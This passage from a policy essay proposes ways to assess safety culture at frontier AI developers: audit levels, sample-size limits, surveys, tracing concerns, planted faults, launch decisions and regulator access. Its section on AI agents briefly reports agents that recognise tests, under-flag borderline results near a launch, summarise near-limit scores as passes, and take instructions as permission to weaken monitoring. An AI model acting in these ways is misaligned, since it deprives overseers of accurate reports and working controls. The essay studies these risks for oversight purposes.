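A culture score doesn't convert into a probability. Suppose a developer's technical evidence puts a risk at 1 in 50,000, twice the limit. Nobody has the data to say whether a culture score of 4.5 out of 5 should halve that estimate or leave it unchanged. A culture assessment is more useful for deciding how far to trust the technical evidence, because good test results are weaker evidence if testers are afraid to report bad ones.

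In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use information about a company's governance and culture in this way. They describe four levels of audit, each relying less on the company's own claims than the one before.

| Level | Length | Evidence about the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Company documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
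| 2 | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Internal safety messages, major decisions as they happen, a safety culture assessment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A full culture assessment appears only at level 3, which they thought might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. But many of the difficulties at level 3 are technical, such as proving that a company has no undisclosed training runs. Culture assessment could start earlier, because asking a tester what happened after she last raised a concern doesn't require that technology.

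Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge whether a company has a culture of actively looking for "latent pathogens", hidden weaknesses that have not yet caused an accident. This is a good standard because an auditor can apply it before anything goes wrong. But Brundage and colleagues give no method for applying it, and they knew of no established precedent for assessing an AI company's risk culture.

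### "Culture is not an operating system"

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against treating culture as something a company can install. They argue that it emerges from an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power, and that its elements are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". For example, a company can appoint an official dissenter, but experiments with teams have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is a formality.

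Safety culture may be measurable even though it emerges from many separate decisions. Inflation does too, and statisticians measure it by sampling prices, not by checking whether the central bank has an inflation policy. Similarly, an assessor should sample what happens when someone raises a problem, and give little credit for simply having a dissenter, a training course or a hotline.

Kroll and colleagues also explain what to look for in the sample. They think permission to raise a concern does not prevent an accident unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but the shuttle launched anyway. The organisation could still have scored well on a survey question about feeling free to speak up.

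The objection is a bigger problem for the 2024 proposal. If a developer needs a score of 4 to get its model approved, it will treat the score as one more component to install and set up a project to reach it. Coaching can then raise the score without changing the culture, as in the earlier model of rewards.

Taken literally, however, the objection goes too far. Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that some team training makes work substantially safer by helping people get past rigid hierarchies. A more modest version of the objection is that an organisation's existing habits will shape any attempt to improve it. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes an example at Norway's rail administration. After an assessment in 2010, the administration put a lot of effort into fixing the problems, but a follow-up in 2011 suggested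 that the fixes had shortcomings similar to the ones they were supposed to cure. An assessor therefore has to come back and measure again, and can't count an action plan as an improvement.

### Why ten companies are too few

A regulator would like to know whether developers with low culture scores go on to have more accidents. The number of companies needed to find out depends on the strength of the relationship. The usual calculation relies on Fisher's *z* transformation, which *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* sets out:

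z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3

Here *r* is the true correlation and *n* is the number of companies. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the relationship. For a correlation of 0.2, Guldenmund's best case for safety climate and safety performance, *z* is 0.203 and the study would need about 194 companies. It would still need 66 companies for the stronger correlation of 0.34 that Christian and colleagues found among groups of workers.

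Perhaps ten companies develop the most advanced AI. A study of ten companies would have about an 8 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, compared with a 5 percent chance of finding a "significant" result if there were no correlation at all. To have an 80 percent chance of detection, the true correlation would have to be about 0.79, far above any in the nuclear or industrial studies.

A significant result from ten companies would also be misleading. The correlation would have to be at least 0.63 in either direction to count as significant, so it would overstate a true correlation of 0.2 by a factor of three or more. About one in 13 significant results would wrongly suggest that a better culture causes more accidents.

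Collecting data for more years doesn't help much, because a company tends to be similar from one year to the next. Twenty years of data on ten companies gives 200 observations. If both a company's culture score and its safety record have a correlation of 0.7 between any two years, those 200 observations contain about as much information as one observation each from 19 separate companies (200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.7²)).

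The accidents that matter most are also rare. Suppose five developers have a weak culture and a 3 percent annual chance of a disaster, and five have a strong culture and a 1 percent chance. The ten would have one disaster every five years on average, and the first would have a 25 percent chance of happening at a developer with a strong culture. By then the scores would be out of date. If a developer with 2,000 staff loses 200 in a year and hires 2,200, only 45 percent of its staff will have been there for the previous year's survey. The models will have changed too, perhaps several times.

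### Many observations inside one company

An assessor can observe much more inside a single company. The imaginary developer with 2,000 employees might have 60 teams, a few hundred safety concerns a year and a dozen launches. That is enough to test some of the measures against each other. For example, the assessor could predict that teams with poor survey answers in the spring will take longer to act on near misses in the autumn. The response times come from records, not the survey, so common-method bias can't produce a correlation between them.

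With 60 teams, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.35. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria before seeing any results. This would stop an assessor from searching dozens of correlations for a good one. If the prediction fails, the assessor should change the questions.

A serious weakness of this design is that all 60 teams have the same chief executive, so comparing them won't show whether he ignores everyone equally. The assessor therefore needs evidence about decisions at the top as well as about teams. A measure that works at one developer may also fail at another.

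### Team surveys

An outside body could send every employee a short questionnaire twice a year and collect the answers itself. It would ask employees whether they raised their latest safety concern, whether anyone answered, whether anything changed and whether they would do it again. The company would get results for each team with at least ten replies, the change since the last survey, and the gap between managers' and other employees' answers.

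Staff should see the results too. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out in a report on offshore oil and gas that sharing an assessment's results can show front-line workers what happened to the concerns they raised.

Managers could distort a team survey by warning people that a bad score will bring in the regulator, or by splitting an unhappy team into two groups of eight, each too small to get a published result. The outside body can prevent the splitting by fixing the list of teams in advance. It can also interview people who leave, since they have less to lose by speaking openly.

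Good scores deserve suspicion even when nobody has manipulated them. In *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (2022), Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker report on their September 2013 survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. For each of 28 items, members chose the closest description of their workplace from five options, which ranged from a very poor culture to a very good one and were listed in random order. The 31 of 76 members who replied described a fairly mature culture. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Investigators found that the co-pilot had seen the post but hadn't told the crew because it seemed far enough away, and that a similar accident had happened three years earlier.

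Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues report that Antonsen had found the same kind of mismatch on Snorre Alpha, where survey results from before the gas blowout contradicted what investigators later found. The two cases show that a good score is weak reassurance. The helicopter paper's title implies that good scores predict bad outcomes, but two accidents are too few to show that, and both inquiries had the benefit of hindsight.

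Bad scores are easier to believe than good ones, because staff rarely gain by inventing them. Brundage and colleagues describe internal Boeing surveys of employees who certified aircraft on the US aviation regulator's behalf, in which 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

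### Following concerns to their outcome

Tracing individual concerns is the most direct way to test whether anyone listens. The assessor should collect concerns from staff as well as from the company's log, because the log omits any concern that nobody wrote down. Suppose the log contains 120 concerns from the past six months. The assessor interviews randomly chosen staff, who describe 50 concerns they raised in that period, and finds only 20 of these in the log. If the log contains the same 40 percent of all concerns, there were probably about 300 in total. The true number may be higher, because people are more likely both to remember serious concerns and to log them.

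The assessor then follows all 50 through messages, tickets and minutes to find out who answered, how long it took and what changed.

| | Concerns | No answer | Share unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Not in the log | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| All | 50 | 10 | 20% |

An assessor who relied on the log would have found a rate of 5 percent instead of 20. The sample included only 50 concerns, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in eight to one in three, but the difference between logged and unlogged concerns is hard to dismiss.

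Some of the 300 concerns will be mistaken, and a company that stopped for all of them would never launch anything. The assessor therefore has to judge whether the person who answered each concern understood it and gave a reason that made sense at the time. Two assessors should judge each case separately, without knowing how the launch turned out, because a reasonable answer can look foolish after an accident.

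The easiest way to cheat is to fill the log with trivia. If 12 of 60 serious concerns went unanswered, managers could cut the unanswered share from 20 to 4 percent by logging 240 typing errors and fixing them all. Sorting concerns by seriousness before counting them prevents this. It is harder to catch a concern falsely marked as resolved. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. A log could have shown that concern as resolved. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen.

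The assessor should therefore ask the people who raised concerns whether they agree with the recorded outcome, and check whether any problem marked as resolved came back. Complaints made through a regulator's whistleblower channel but never raised inside the company would also be a reason to doubt a clean log.

### Near misses

For each near miss, the assessor needs to know when the event happened, when someone noticed it, when they reported it, when somebody first acted, and when someone confirmed that the fix worked. An AI developer's near misses might include an agent that got access to a system it shouldn't have, or a safety filter that someone left off overnight.

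The results should include reports that are still open. Suppose a team closes four reports in five days each and leaves six others open for more than 90 days. An average based only on closed reports would be five days because it would leave out the six longest delays.

An assessor can separate how often things go wrong from how often people report them by planting harmless faults, with the knowledge of one or two executives. Software engineers do something similar when they deliberately cause failures in live systems to test how well they recover. Suppose one developer reports 42 near misses and catches 14 of 20 planted faults. It probably had about 60 near misses. Another reports 10 near misses and catches 2 of the 20 faults, which suggests about 100. The second estimate is very rough, and the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to several hundred. Planted faults may also be easier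 or harder to spot than real ones. Even so, these estimates are a much better basis for comparison than the number of reports alone, which would make the second developer look safer.

Planted faults also come close to testing whether a company looks for its own hidden weaknesses, which is what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge. The method would stop working if staff found out which faults were fake, and too many false alarms would waste their time and annoy them.

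A team can make its response times look shorter by recording a late start time or by closing a report with a token fix, such as a reminder email. Assessors can check the recorded start time against automatic system logs. If the same near miss happens again, the fix probably didn't work. Recurring deviations were also the most promising measure in ISPE's trial with drug plants.

### When safety and the launch date conflict

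A dozen launches a year are too few for statistics, but an assessor can read every file. The assessor should start from a complete list of launches and large training runs, so that the company can't offer only favorable examples. For each one, the file should show which safety tests were unfinished or borderline, who wanted to wait, who decided and whether the date changed. The assessor can then write a short history of each conflict and count how often the company delayed, reduced the launch's scope, accepted the risk or changed its limit.

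The most important thing to assess is whether the company decided in advance what would stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues describe how managers at large technology companies agree beforehand how much unreliability a service may have. If the service exceeds that limit, they delay new features. Executives can overrule the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An AI developer could treat borderline test results the same way, and an assessor could count the recorded overrides. However, technology companies also lose money when their services fail. An AI developer may lose nothing by launching a model that is slightly too dangerous, so its managers will be more tempted to override the limit.

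Companies could make it look as if safety concerns had delayed a launch by announcing an unrealistic date and then moving it to the one they had always planned. They could also settle the real argument by phone, leaving no written record. The assessor can compare the file with computing schedules and marketing contracts, which show the date people were actually working towards. If a developer has recorded no conflicts across twelve launches, the assessor should ask the testers whether there were any.

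### When AI agents do much of the work

Suppose an AI agent runs the imaginary developer's tests for dangerous capabilities and writes summaries for a human tester to approve. A new model scores just under the limit, the agent writes "pass", and the tester approves the summary. The staff aren't afraid to raise concerns, but they don't know the score was close, so the survey, the log and the near-miss reports all look fine.

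Human approval offers less protection than it seems to. Kroll and colleagues write that people are generally ineffective as a backup to automation, because they become complacent and lose track of what is happening when they aren't in control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the danger. A tester who reviews 200 summaries in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the tester approves a bad one, the company may blame the tester when the workload was the problem. An assessor could insert errors into some summaries and count how many the tester misses.

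Replacing people with copies of one model also removes a safeguard assumed in staff surveys, that different people notice different things. If ten testers each have an independent 30 percent chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. If ten copies of a model share the same blind spot, the chance may stay at 30 percent.

In some ways, agents are easier to assess than people. They leave detailed logs, and an assessor can run the same situation hundreds of times, which would be impossible with a human tester. For example, an agent might flag a borderline result in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 60 when its instructions mention a launch on Friday. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are in a test, so the assessor should also check the logs of real work.

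The instructions that staff give to agents are also useful evidence. A manager who would never tell a tester to keep quiet about borderline results may unthinkingly write "report failures only" in an agent's instructions. The permissions matter too, because OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues count safety culture among the parts of a company that change more slowly, which auditors might assess once or twice a year. That schedule is reasonable for the staff. But a developer that switches its agents to a new model has in effect replaced much of its workforce overnight, so the assessor should repeat the agent tests after each switch.

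### Who sees the results, and who can act on them

Testers will say less to an assessor who can shut down their project. The FDA separated its assessors from its inspectors for this reason. At the other extreme, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They note that auditors can assess safety culture as part of governance. The institutes could then act on the findings, but testers would be less candid with the auditors.

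Kroll and colleagues argue for some outside pressure because they expect voluntary commitments to become a mere appearance of compliance when safety conflicts with a company's interests. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors conduct the audits while public authorities set the standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent audits. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that dividing the job prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI.

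A sensible compromise is to separate opinions from events. The assessor would keep survey answers and interview notes confidential. The regulator would receive incident times, launch decisions and the outcomes of concerns, without the names of the people who raised those concerns. Before the first interview, the assessor and the company would agree in writing on the exceptions to confidentiality, including an immediate danger to the public and retaliation against anyone who talked. Some staff would still hold back, but they would know what the assessor might have to pass on.

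The regulator could then punish a company for refusing access, falsifying records or ignoring the findings, but not for a low survey score. Managers might respond by writing less down. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and the regulator could do the same when a launch has no decision record. This would work best where the law or a code already requires companies to keep such records, as the EU's Code does for its signatories.

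How assessors are paid also matters. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Culture assessors can end up with a similar mix of work, as Shabas Solutions did in the drug industry. Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the audited company must pay for level 3 audits. A regulator could meet that condition by collecting a levy from all large developers and using it to pay the assessors. A permanent scheme would also need to give assessors a legal right of access, which today's embedded assessors lack.

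A culture finding can justify a closer look at a company, but a regulator should not pause the company's work because of that finding alone, since these measures are too uncertain to risk a mistaken pause. If one testing team's concerns keep going unanswered, for example, the regulator could order an independent test of the models that team approved, which would set the company back a few weeks if the finding was a false alarm.
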